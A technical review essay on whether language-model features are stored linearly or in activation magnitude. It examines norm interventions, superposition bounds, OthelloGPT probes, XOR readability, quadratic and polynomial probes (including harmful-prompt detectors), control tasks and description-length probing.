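In OPT, restoring attention helped more after rescalings, so the link between direction and attention didn't hold even in another LayerNorm model. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, rescalings did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the difference, but it can't be the whole explanation, because RMSNorm removes a change of scale just as completely as LayerNorm does.

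A difference in typical norms might explain the reversal. Vardhan and Teja give norms for Pythia-410M but not for TinyLlama. If TinyLlama's activations have a norm of about 2.5, then δ = 2 multiplies them by 0.2 or 1.8, which is a drastic change. If the norm is below 2, the smaller factor is negative, so the rescaling also flips the activation's direction.

Differences in norm could also explain why the ratio grows with model size. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio was 24.4 at δ = 5 and 6.0 at δ = 10, close to the smaller model's 23.2 at δ = 2 and 5.4 at δ = 5. Activations about twice as long in the larger model would produce roughly this pattern. Setting δ to a fixed fraction of each activation's norm would test both explanations.

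Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that five random seeds give limited statistical power. This isn't a serious problem for the main comparison, since the gap of almost 19 points at δ = 5 is several times the reported standard errors. A greater limitation is that they report agreement results for only one model, Pythia-410M, and one grammatical rule. The experiment shows that Pythia's output depends on the norms of its activations, but not that those norms encode anything about the sentence.

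### Longer vectors during reasoning

Zhang, Ding and colleagues make a larger claim about norms in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, an ICML 2026 spotlight paper that proposes the norm as a signal of how intensively a model is reasoning. They studied Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and two Llama models trained on the outputs of a reasoning model.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, a network that rebuilds activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary, each scaled by a strength. They then had the models answer the same questions with and without written-out reasoning, and selected the five latents in each layer whose average strength rose most when the model reasoned. The strength of these "reasoning latents" and the norm both increased greatly in roughly the last quarter of the layers. The rank correlation between strength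 and norm was 0.84 to 0.88 in the four models for which they report it.

That correlation is across layers, and norms tend to grow with depth because each block adds something to the residual stream. If the norm is 10, 20, 40 and 80 in four successive layers and a latent's strength is 1, 2, 3 and 5, their rank correlation is 1, whatever the latent represents. The other measures that Zhang and colleagues tried, such as the entropy of each layer's predictions, mostly had negative correlations, which would happen if those measures fall with depth. A correlation across tokens within one layer would be much more informative.

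Two of their other results avoid this problem. In layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, activations were consistently longer when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. In the last quarter of the layers, the norm correlated with the entropy of the model's final prediction, at 0.52 to 0.67. This entropy is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. The final prediction is the same whichever layer one measures, so depth alone can't produce this correlation.

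The second result fits poorly with one of their explanations, that important tokens need longer activations to make the right next token stand out. If that were true, longer activations should accompany more confident predictions, but they accompany less confident ones. Qwen3 and Llama also apply RMSNorm just before the output layer, so extra length there cannot make a prediction more confident.

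Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof, based mainly on Pythagoras's theorem, that the norm tracks the reasoning latents. They treat the average activation during reasoning as the sum of a base vector and a reasoning vector, which they assume are nearly perpendicular. They checked this assumption for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B and report a norm of about 186 for the base vector and 117 for the reasoning vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.057. The sum then has a norm of about 225, so reasoning lengthens the average activation by about a fifth.

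This argument applies to features other than reasoning too, because adding any large vector perpendicular to the base makes an activation longer, whether the vector represents reasoning, French or computer code. Zhang and colleagues accept that a token can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to their latents, and they call the norm a coarse measure.

The proof also implies that reasoning is not a magnitude-coded feature. The reasoning vector has a direction, and the sum of five latents has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with it. A linear probe could read the projection onto that direction, which other features would affect less than they affect the norm. The activation gets longer as a side effect of the feature's ordinary intensity along that direction.

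To test whether the model needs its long activations, Zhang and colleagues shrank them to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. As a control, they shrank the same proportion of randomly chosen ones. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), a set of varied reasoning tasks (BBH) and difficult science questions (GPQA):

| Share of activations shrunk | GSM8K | BBH | GPQA |
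|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 85.3% | 58.8% |
| 0.5%, longest | 92.3% | 69.8% | 28.8% |
| 0.5%, random | 95.1% | 81.6% | 53.3% |
| 5%, longest | 33.6% | 31.2% | 0.0% |
| 5%, random | 61.3% | 47.8% | 5.6% |

The smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern, and the Llama models showed a milder version of it on most tests. For Qwen3-32B, the random results seem to be printed under the wrong benchmarks. The one listed for BBH is 96.44%, which is well above the undisturbed BBH score of 85.79% but identical to the undisturbed GSM8K score.

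Shrinking an activation to a tenth of its length doesn't change what the next block reads, but it makes later updates ten times as large relative to the activation. In the earlier example, Δ = (0, 2) turns (10, 0) by 11.3°, but turns (1, 0) by 63.4°. The intervention therefore overwrites much of what earlier layers stored. Even after both have shrunk to a tenth, an update of a given size turns a long activation less than a short one. Shrinking the long ones still does more damage, which suggests that their tokens matter more to the answer. This doesn't show that the model uses their length, because a token such as "but" or "therefore" could be important for its content and have a long activation because it has many strong features.

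Zhang and colleagues also used the norm to improve the models' answers. One method runs a layer again whenever an activation has an unusually large norm. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 60% to 70%. Another method generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest total norm. Because the total is summed over all tokens, it grows with the length of the answer, so this method may partly select for longer reasoning. Either method could work even if the model itself doesn't use the norm, because the norm helps researchers find important tokens.

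A more direct test would swap the norms of two activations in the same layer while keeping their directions fixed. If the norm stores a feature, each output should shift towards what the model would produce if that feature had the other activation's value. Multiplying activations by random or fixed factors, as in the experiments by Vardhan and Teja and by Zhang and colleagues, can show that a model is sensitive to length, but not what the length represents.

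## Why might large models keep most features linearly readable?

Large models might keep most features linearly readable because a single neuron can read a direction in one step and a wide layer has room for a huge number of directions. Neither reason rules out magnitude-coded features. The experimental evidence also mostly favours linear features, though some of it is weaker than it first looks.

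### What the linear parts of a transformer require

A transformer reads activations linearly in two places. An attention head multiplies the activations of earlier tokens by a fixed matrix and adds the results to the current token's activation, giving more weight to tokens that it scores as relevant. The unembedding, the model's last layer, scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector, and these scores determine the next token's probabilities. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that these linear maps force features into fixed subspaces, which would explain why linear probes succeed so often.

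Their theorem covers features that they call communicable. A feature f is communicable if at least two texts share a value of it and some weighting φ of the linear map's outputs recovers that value:

φᵀWh(c) = g(f(c)) for every text c

Here h(c) is the activation for the text, W is the matrix of the attention head or unembedding, and g turns the feature's value into a number. The theorem also assumes that layers add their outputs to the residual stream and that the same weights apply at every position. Under its assumptions, the information about f lies in the same subspace for all texts.

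To see why, let w = Wᵀφ, so that the left-hand side becomes w·h(c). If two texts have the same value of f, their activations must have the same dot product with w, so the activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The linear map therefore computes f entirely from the projection of h(c) onto w.

The theorem is correct, but it comes close to restating its own assumption, because a feature counts as communicable only if a linear map can already recover it. The theorem doesn't establish how many of a model's features are communicable.

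A linear map can also copy a feature without extracting its value. If a feature is stored as a radius within a plane, an attention head can copy the whole plane to another token, where a later layer can compute the radius. Only the unembedding strictly requires information to be in linear form, because no further layer follows it. This constrains how the model represents its next-token prediction, but not every feature computed in earlier layers.

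The rest of the transformer is less linear:

- *Normalisation.* Saurez and colleagues prove that LayerNorm maps a feature's direction to another fixed direction, unless all the direction's entries are equal. But it also divides the feature's strength by a number that depends on every other feature. Suppose a feature has strength 2 when on and 1 when off. After scaling to norm 1, "on" becomes 0.10 if the other features have a combined norm of 20, while "off" becomes 0.20 if they have a norm of 5. A threshold that worked before normalisation can fail after it.
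- *Attention scores.* The relevance score between two tokens has the form hᵢᵀMhⱼ, which multiplies their activations together. When a token attends to itself, this is a quadratic function of one activation. If M picks out a single coordinate p, the score is p², which is the same for 3 and −3. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in this way may not obey their theorem.
- *Feed-forward layers.* One neuron can read a direction, and two with opposite weights can read an absolute value, as in the third layer of BlueDot's classifier.

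The last point supports a more modest argument for linear features, which Garg and colleagues quote from Elhage and colleagues (2022). A neuron in the next layer can select a linear feature in a single step, but not a non-linear one. Linear features are therefore easier to use, and training may favour them for that reason.

To test what happens without a linear output layer, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97 (where 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 leaves a remainder of 1) and replaced its unembedding with a small non-linear network. The model was about 95% accurate on new examples, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle instead, and the linear probe succeeded.

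So a model with a non-linear reader does not have to make its answer linearly readable. This result also counts against applying the theorem to ordinary transformers as a whole. Every layer except the last has feed-forward layers after it, so a feature in the middle of a normal model also has non-linear readers, much like the answer in this experiment.

They also found evidence in pre-trained language models, where they used the direction of the activation for a name, such as "France", to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head was right 83% of the time for five countries and 52% for six emotions. These figures are probably slightly too high, because they come from the best of many heads. Every class also had a name, so the test provides little evidence about features without one.

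### How many features fit

If large models didn't have enough room to give each feature its own direction, they might have to store features in magnitude, as the smallest GRUs apparently did. Garg and colleagues' bounds for linear and non-linear reading help show how likely that is.

They consider m features with values between −1 and 1, and require a probe to recover every feature to within an error ε, whichever k of them are active. Leaving out constants and the dependence on ε, the bounds are:

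| Type of reader | Enough dimensions | Necessary dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | k log(m/k) | – |
| Linear | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The k² comes from interference between features. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of roughly 1/√d, so each active feature slightly disturbs the probes for all the others. In the worst case, all k disturbances have the same sign and add up to k/√d. Keeping this sum below ε takes about k²/ε² dimensions, and the factor log m allows for pairs of directions with unusually large dot products.

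The lower bound is harder to prove because the vector used to probe for a feature can differ from the vector that represents it. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some probe must overlap by more than ε/k with each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the probe's error above ε.

They also prove that a probe with an added constant and ReLU still needs roughly k² dimensions. A ReLU never reverses the order of two scores, so if a threshold on its output separates two classes, a threshold on its input does too. A single neuron therefore has the same limit as a linear probe, and only a readout with more than one step can avoid it.

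The k² requirement is for a guarantee that covers every combination of features, including ones that never occur. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) instead asks how many dimensions are enough for one fixed set of active features, with high probability. If the directions are random, some disturbances are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Their sum is typically about √k/√d, so the number of dimensions needed grows with k rather than k².

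The difference is large in practice. Suppose there are a million features and no noise, and that active features have the value 1. An error below 0.5 is then small enough to tell active features from inactive ones. The formulas in the two proofs give these numbers of dimensions:

| Active features | Enough for every combination | Enough for one combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
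| 100 | 2.2 million | 15,300 |

LLaMA-2-13B, for comparison, has 5,120 dimensions in its residual stream. The total number of features has little effect. With ten active features, going from a million features to a billion raises the last figure from 1,530 to about 2,080.

Vompa's more generous result depends on stronger assumptions, namely that the directions are uniformly random and independent of the features' values. In a trained model, related features such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which helps a probe when they occur together but causes errors when only one of them does. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

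Both papers also assume that activations are sums of feature vectors. They show that a wide layer can hold a great many linear features, but they don't compare this with storing features in magnitude. Garg and colleagues leave open the question of how much capacity such alternatives have, including the one that Csordás and colleagues found.

Large models may also keep features linearly readable because linear codes tolerate small errors. Vompa points out that a network could save space by storing a list of the active features and their values. But a small error in a list entry could turn one feature into a different one, and gradient-based training would struggle to learn a code with such jumps. With a linear code, a small error in the activation causes only a small error in what a probe reads.

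### How Othello went from non-linear to linear

In one well-known case, a representation in OthelloGPT looked non-linear because researchers had used the wrong labels. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes OthelloGPT as an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. The model learns to predict which moves are legal from lists of moves alone, without any description of the board.

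Li and colleagues (2022) could recover the board from the network's activations, but they seemed to need non-linear probes to do it. They had labelled each square as black, white or empty. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes worked.

Suppose the network places a square at 1 on some axis if the piece there belongs to the player about to move, and at −1 if it belongs to the opponent:

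| Player to move | Piece on the square | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | 1 |

A threshold at 0 on the projection separates "mine" from "yours" perfectly. But if the four combinations of piece colour and player to move are equally common, black and white pieces both have an average projection of 0, so a linear probe for colour fails. Colour is the XOR of "mine" and "black to move". A non-linear probe can learn to combine the two, which makes the network appear to store the board non-linearly.

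The labels "mine" and "yours", which linear probes can read, also suit the network's task. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own, whichever colour the player has. A network that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" can learn this rule once, whereas one that represents them as black and white would need a version for each player.

Later work has confirmed how well the new labels fit. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes on the fifth layer were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 new games. When the researchers deleted the directions each probe used and trained a new one, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing among three classes. They concluded that the network has only one representation of the board, but the test rules out only a second *linear* one, because the retrained probe would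 also have missed a copy stored in magnitude.

Separate linear probes can still overlook how their directions relate to one another. The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, which makes 192 combinations of square and state. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* trained a probe that instead learns one vector for each square, one for each state, and a matrix that binds them. To bind a square to a state, the probe multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give (3, 1, 6, 2). The matrix then maps these products into activation space. The researchers could recover the ordinary linear probes from this probe's parameters. This suggests that the linear directions may be projections of a more structured representation, although the board remains linearly readable.

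Researchers should check whether a related label would be linearly readable before concluding that a network stores a feature non-linearly. Relabelling doesn't always help, because a linear probe can fail even with the right label. In BlueDot's classifier, a linear probe failed on "mentions a country", which was clearly the right label because it was one of the network's own outputs.

### XORs that language models make readable

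Colour in Othello was hard to read with a linear probe because it was an XOR. But language models sometimes make XORs linearly readable even when the models have no obvious use for them.

A 2024 experiment on LLaMA-2-13B used true and false statements about where cities are, along with their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes on layer 14 could detect whether a statement began with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of these two features almost perfectly, although it has no obvious use in the model. Subtracting each group's mean activation from the statements with and without "not" left linear probes unable to detect that word, as the equal-means theorem predicts, but they could still detect the XOR.

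One possible reason is that the XOR of two features is broadly useful. If a model has separate directions for both features and their XOR, a linear probe can read any yes-or-no function of the two, so later layers could use whichever one they needed.

The XOR could also be a by-product of interference, if the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. Let feature A add (1, 0, 0) to the activation and feature B add (0, 1, 0), but let the two together produce a small extra term of 0.1 on the third axis:

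| Features present | Activation | x₁ + x₂ − 20x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| A only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| B only | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1, 0.1) | 0 |

The linear score in the last column equals the XOR exactly. The extra term can be tiny, as long as it lies outside the plane of the other two vectors and the noise in its direction is even smaller. Attention could easily produce such a term, because a head that carries information about both features has to divide its attention weight between them.

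The interference account fits one detail of the experiment well. The presence of "not" and the name "Alice" showed up in the three directions along which activations varied most, while their XOR showed up only from the sixth direction onwards. The evidence on whether XORs arise by chance is less clear. The experimenter shuffled the model's weights, repeated the tests, and concluded that chance did not explain the XORs. But in a separate test, XORs became linearly readable in small random ReLU networks without any training.

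The finding may not be general. In a similar test on another model, using product reviews, probes were over 90% accurate for the individual features but at most 75% accurate for their XOR. If all four combinations are equally common, a probe that detects "A or B" is right about the XOR in three cases out of four, so 75% is no evidence that the model represents the XOR. OthelloGPT seems to be another exception, because if it had kept a strong direction for the XOR of "mine" and "black to move", linear probes could have read colour from the start.

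No model could make every XOR of its features linearly readable. If n features can occur in any combination, a theorem by Forster implies that reading the XORs of all their subsets takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features, this is about 5,800, more than LLaMA-2-13B has. XORs of pairs need far fewer dimensions, since 25 features have only 300 pairs.

A feature stored as an absolute value could also become linearly readable as a by-product of other computation. A ReLU turns a projection p into (p + |p|)/2, which includes |p|. In a transformer, a feed-forward layer that responds to p adds its output to the residual stream, where a linear probe might then find the magnitude. A feature could therefore be stored as a magnitude in one layer and be linearly readable in the next, as "country" was in BlueDot's classifier.

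### Word identity and inflection

The strongest evidence of a common feature becoming less linear comes from *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025). They trained probes on each layer of 25 language models to predict a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The data covered six languages, but they tested most models only on English.

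Inflection stayed linearly readable at every layer. Linear probes were usually 90% to 100% accurate, and a small non-linear network did no better. For lemmas, linear probes started at 80% to 100% accuracy and then declined, falling from 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large and from 95% to 25% for Turkish. The non-linear network's accuracy declined less, and Li and Subramani concluded that models encode lemmas increasingly non-linearly in deeper layers.

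Their own comparison across languages makes this conclusion doubtful, because linear probes outperformed the non-linear ones on lemmas by 20 to 50 percentage points. The gap narrowed in later layers, but that could mean that both probes were finding less information. The identity of the current word may be less useful when the model is about to predict the next one.

The design of the probes might explain some of the pattern. The non-linear probe had to compress each activation into 64 hidden units before choosing among thousands of lemmas, while the linear probe had no such bottleneck. The non-linear probe was therefore not simply a more powerful version of the linear one on this task.

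Some of the lost accuracy could be due to how Li and Subramani trained the linear probe. They used ridge regression, with a target of 1 for the correct lemma and 0 for all others. Suppose three equally common lemmas lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. Least squares gives the middle lemma a score of 1/3 everywhere, while the outer two get 1/3 − x/2 and 1/3 + x/2. One of the outer lemmas therefore scores highest at every point except 0, where all three tie. Logistic regression can identify the middle lemma by giving it a higher constant. Comparing logistic regression with a much wider non-linear network would help to show how much of the decline reflects non-linear storage.

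## Which probes can recover a magnitude-coded feature, and what do they cost?

A quadratic probe can recover a feature stored as an absolute value, a radius or a norm, and a simpler probe is enough if the researcher already knows which form the feature takes. More flexible probes need more labelled examples. A harder problem is that a probe that can square and multiply may compute the feature itself from other information in the activation, so its success is weak evidence about what the network has computed.

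### The norm and the distance from a centre

The smallest probe takes only the norm of each activation and learns two parameters, a slope and a constant. These can separate two shells around zero in any number of dimensions. A linear probe on activations scaled to unit length cannot recover the norm, so it mainly serves as a control. Rescaling is more useful before training a flexible probe, such as a quadratic one. If that probe still finds the feature, the feature can probably survive a normalisation layer.

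The norm is the distance from zero, and a network may measure magnitude from some other centre c. A probe can find that centre because

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖²

The squared distance from an activation x to a center c is ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖². The second term is linear in x and the third is constant, so a researcher can append ‖x‖² to each activation as an extra entry and train an ordinary linear probe on the longer vector. This adds one weight, and training remains convex. For circles of radius 1 and 2 around (10, 0), the score ‖x‖² − 20x₁ + 97.5 is −1.5 on the inner circle and 1.5 on the outer one.

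Distance weights every direction equally, so it detects a feature poorly when the feature occupies only a few directions. Suppose a feature changes the radius in one plane from 1 to 2, while 62 other directions contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance rises by 3 on average, but the noise gives it a standard deviation of about 11, so the AUC is only about 0.58. A quadratic probe can learn to ignore those 62 directions.

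### Reading the shape from the eigenvalues

A quadratic probe scores an activation x by xᵀAx + wᵀx + b, where A is a symmetric matrix. If the activation has two entries, the quadratic term is a₁₁x₁² + 2a₁₂x₁x₂ + a₂₂x₂². The score is linear in the weights A, w and b, so logistic regression can fit them using the entries, their squares and their pairwise products as inputs.

The entries of A are hard to interpret one by one. Any symmetric matrix, however, has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … (its eigenvectors), each with a number λ (its eigenvalue), such that

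xᵀAx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvalue is the weight that the probe gives to the squared projection onto one direction. For example, the matrix A with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) has eigenvalue 4 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). The points where xᵀAx equals 4 form an ellipse that extends 1 unit from the centre along (1, 1) and 2 units along (1, −1).

| Eigenvalues of A | Boundary | What the probe reads |
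|---|---|---|
| One large, the rest near zero | Two parallel planes | The absolute value of one projection |
| Two equal, the rest near zero | A circle in one plane | A radius within that plane |
| All of the same sign | An ellipsoid, or a sphere if they are equal | Distance from a centre |
| Two of opposite sign, the rest near zero | A hyperbola | A product of two projections, as in an XOR |

Real cases can fall between these rows, as BlueDot's classifier does with its elongated ellipse.

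The linear weights w move the centre. If p is the projection onto one eigenvector and u is the linear weight along it, then

λp² + up = λ(p + u/2λ)² − u²/4λ

so the centre lies at p = −u/2λ. With λ = 1 and u = −20 it lies at 10, as in the example of the two circles. When λ is close to zero, the centre is so far away that the probe is effectively linear along that axis.

Eigenvalues also depend on the units of the activations. Suppose two entries have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and a probe trained on standardised activations gives both squares a weight of 1. The boundary is a circle in standardised units, but the weights for the raw activations are 1/9 and 1, which make it an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. Researchers need to convert A back to raw units before they interpret its shape. They also need to check how far activations vary along each eigenvector, because an eigenvalue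 of 10 adds only 0.1 to the score if the projections are ±0.1, whereas an eigenvalue of 1 adds 9 if they are ±3. Refitting the probe to shuffled labels shows how large the eigenvalues can get from noise alone.

### Counting parameters

A symmetric matrix for activations of width d has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. This comes to 2,080 at width 64 and 8,390,656 at width 4,096, which is typical of a mid-sized language model. With w and b included, the probes compare as follows:

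| Probe | Parameters at width 64 | Parameters at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm alone | 2 | 2 |
| Linear, on unit-length activations | 65 | 4,097 |
| Distance from a learned centre | 66 | 4,098 |
| Quadratic, rank 2 | 195 | 12,291 |
| Quadratic, full | 2,145 | 8,394,753 |
| Multilayer, 64 hidden units | 4,225 | 262,273 |

Few datasets have enough labels for 8 million weights. The usual remedy is a low-rank matrix, which replaces A with a sum over R learned directions:

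xᵀAx = Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·x)²

Two directions are enough for a radius within a plane, and at width 4,096 they need 8,194 parameters instead of 8.4 million. But the researcher has to choose R in advance, and training is no longer convex, so different random starts can produce different probes. The researcher can instead keep only the directions along which activations vary most and fit a full A to those. With eight directions, A has 36 distinct entries, but the probe will miss a magnitude stored in a direction with little variance.

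A multilayer probe is more flexible, because with enough ReLU units it can approximate any smooth boundary. However, it has no eigenvalues to read, so finding the boundary's shape takes further analysis. A multilayer probe also failed on the smallest GRUs, where a probe that removed one stored token at a time succeeded.

Researchers sometimes use multilayer probes only to check whether a linear probe misses anything. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds when testing whether models track which way an observer is facing. They reached the same conclusions with each and reported the linear results.

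### Parse depth as a squared length

An early quadratic probe looked for grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT and ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs, represent a sentence's parse tree. A word's depth is the number of steps between it and the root of that tree. In "The dog chased cats", the root "chased" has depth 0, "dog" and "cats" have depth 1, and "the" has depth 2. The probe learns a matrix B and predicts

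depth ≈ ‖Bh‖² = hᵀBᵀBh

This is a quadratic probe with A = BᵀB and no linear term. A matrix of this form has no negative eigenvalues, so the predicted depth cannot fall as an activation moves directly away from zero. A second version uses ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² to predict the number of steps between two words.

Squared lengths suit trees because of Pythagoras's theorem. If "chased" is at (0, 0, 0) and every step down the tree adds 1 along a new axis, then "dog" is at (1, 0, 0), "cats" at (0, 1, 0) and "the" at (1, 0, 1). Their squared lengths are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are the depths of the words in the tree. The squared distance from "the" to "cats" is 3, which is the number of steps between them. Hewitt and Manning give a more practical reason, which is that squares consistently worked better.

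The probe was trained on English newspaper sentences with hand-annotated syntax trees. The baseline passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an LSTM with random weights.

| Representation | Tree edges correct | Root identified | Rank correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words linked in order, no model | 48.9% | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| Random LSTM | 59.8% | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% | 0.87 |
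| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% | 0.89 |

Probes whose matrix B had 64 to 128 rows recovered parse trees as well as probes with a full matrix, although the activations had 768 or 1,024 entries. The activations therefore encode the trees in a fairly small subspace.

The random LSTM already reaches a correlation of 0.75, which means much of the depth result does not depend on the model having learned to use context in training. The table also has no linear probe for depth. In the four-word example, adding up a word's coordinates gives its depth just as well as adding up their squares, so a linear probe would succeed too. If steps could point in either direction along their axes, the linear probe would fail, but the squared length would still give the depth. The results show that a squared norm can recover depth, but establishing that depth is magnitude-coded would require a comparison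 with ordinary regression.

Reviewers raised a different objection, that a probe could simply predict each word's parent in the tree. Hewitt and Manning agreed that it could, and that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately. They chose the stricter probe because it tests a specific claim about geometry.

### Polynomial probes for harmful prompts

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the quadratic probe to the fifth degree and used it to detect harmful prompts. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens to get one vector z, and scored it by

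b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Without the low-rank form, the fifth-degree term alone would have about 10¹⁸ weights at width 4,096. With it, each degree needs 262,208.

They trained the linear probe first, froze it, added the quadratic term, froze that, and so on. Stopping at any degree therefore leaves a working probe. The training data came from WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 labelled prompts that includes many adversarial ones, meant to fool safety systems. The table gives the F1 score on the separate test set, which is high only if a probe catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms:

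| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Multilayer | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The bilinear probe is a low-rank quadratic with A = BᵀB, as in the structural probe. The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points of accuracy, which are small differences on a test set of 1,725 prompts, where one point is about 17 prompts. For Qwen, the gain was 1.85 points on held-out prompts from the training set but almost zero on the test set, so the polynomial probe's extra flexibility seems to have let it fit something specific to the training data.

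Gains were larger in other tests. On some models, accuracy on particular categories of harm rose by up to 10%. When Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma probes to ToxicChat, a different collection of prompts, F1 rose from 46.3 to 57.7, and the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged fell from 12.5% to 8.0%.

Harmfulness therefore seems to be mostly linear in these models, with some additional signal that a polynomial can detect. That signal need not be a magnitude, because the polynomial can also use products and odd powers. Oldfield and colleagues inspected the quadratic term by listing pairs of entries. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, the strongest pairs they report each added about 0.005 to a total score of 18.11, and they acknowledge that people find such dense combinations hard to interpret. The eigenvalues of the quadratic term might be easier to interpret. The learned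 λs are not eigenvalues, because the directions u need not be perpendicular, but a researcher can build A from the λs and their directions and compute its eigenvalues.

Averaging over tokens could also have hidden magnitudes. If two tokens have projections of 3 and −3, their average is 0, the same as for two tokens with projections of 0. Squaring the projections before averaging would give 9 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

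To save computation, Oldfield and colleagues also ran the polynomial as a cascade, which stops once the estimated probability of harm falls outside a set range, such as 0.1 to 0.9. The cascade nearly matched the full polynomial with little more computation than the linear probe. It would work badly for a rare magnitude-coded feature. If 1% of prompts had the feature, the linear stage would give every prompt a probability of about 0.01, and the cascade would stop before it reached the quadratic term that could detect the feature.

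### Control tasks

Suppose sentiment lies along one direction, from −3 for hostile to 3 for enthusiastic. A quadratic probe can detect "expresses a strong opinion" without error by squaring the projection, even if no later layer uses that property. If two features each have their own axis with values of ±1, the probe can also read their XOR by multiplying the two projections, whether or not the network ever computes it. With a thousand such features, a quadratic probe could read any of 499,500 pairwise XORs.

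To measure how much a probe can do on its own, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it labels that the network had no reason to represent. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45 and kept it fixed in all contexts. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A second pair of tasks asked the probe to find each word's parent in the parse tree, with the control randomly telling each word to pick itself, the first word or the last word. These are results for layer 1 of ELMo:

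| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech: linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech: 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech: 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Parent word: bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Parent word: 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The large multilayer probe gained 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so its gain on real tags may come from memorisation. The bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by hᵢᵀAhⱼ and is closely related to the quadratic probe, also memorised well. Hewitt and Liang found that a small hidden layer, fewer training examples or a penalty on large weights improved selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

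Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because word identity is easier to decode from the first layer.

A control for a magnitude-coded feature should assign random labels to something that recurs across texts. If every text is unique and gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new texts, so the control is useless. For "mentions a country", a researcher could assign random labels to country names, then test whether a quadratic probe learns them as easily as it learns the feature. Always preferring simple probes would not help, because a linear probe that performs at chance on the real feature isn't selective, even if it can memorise very little.

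### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigned to it. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to transmit the next, retraining as more labels arrive.

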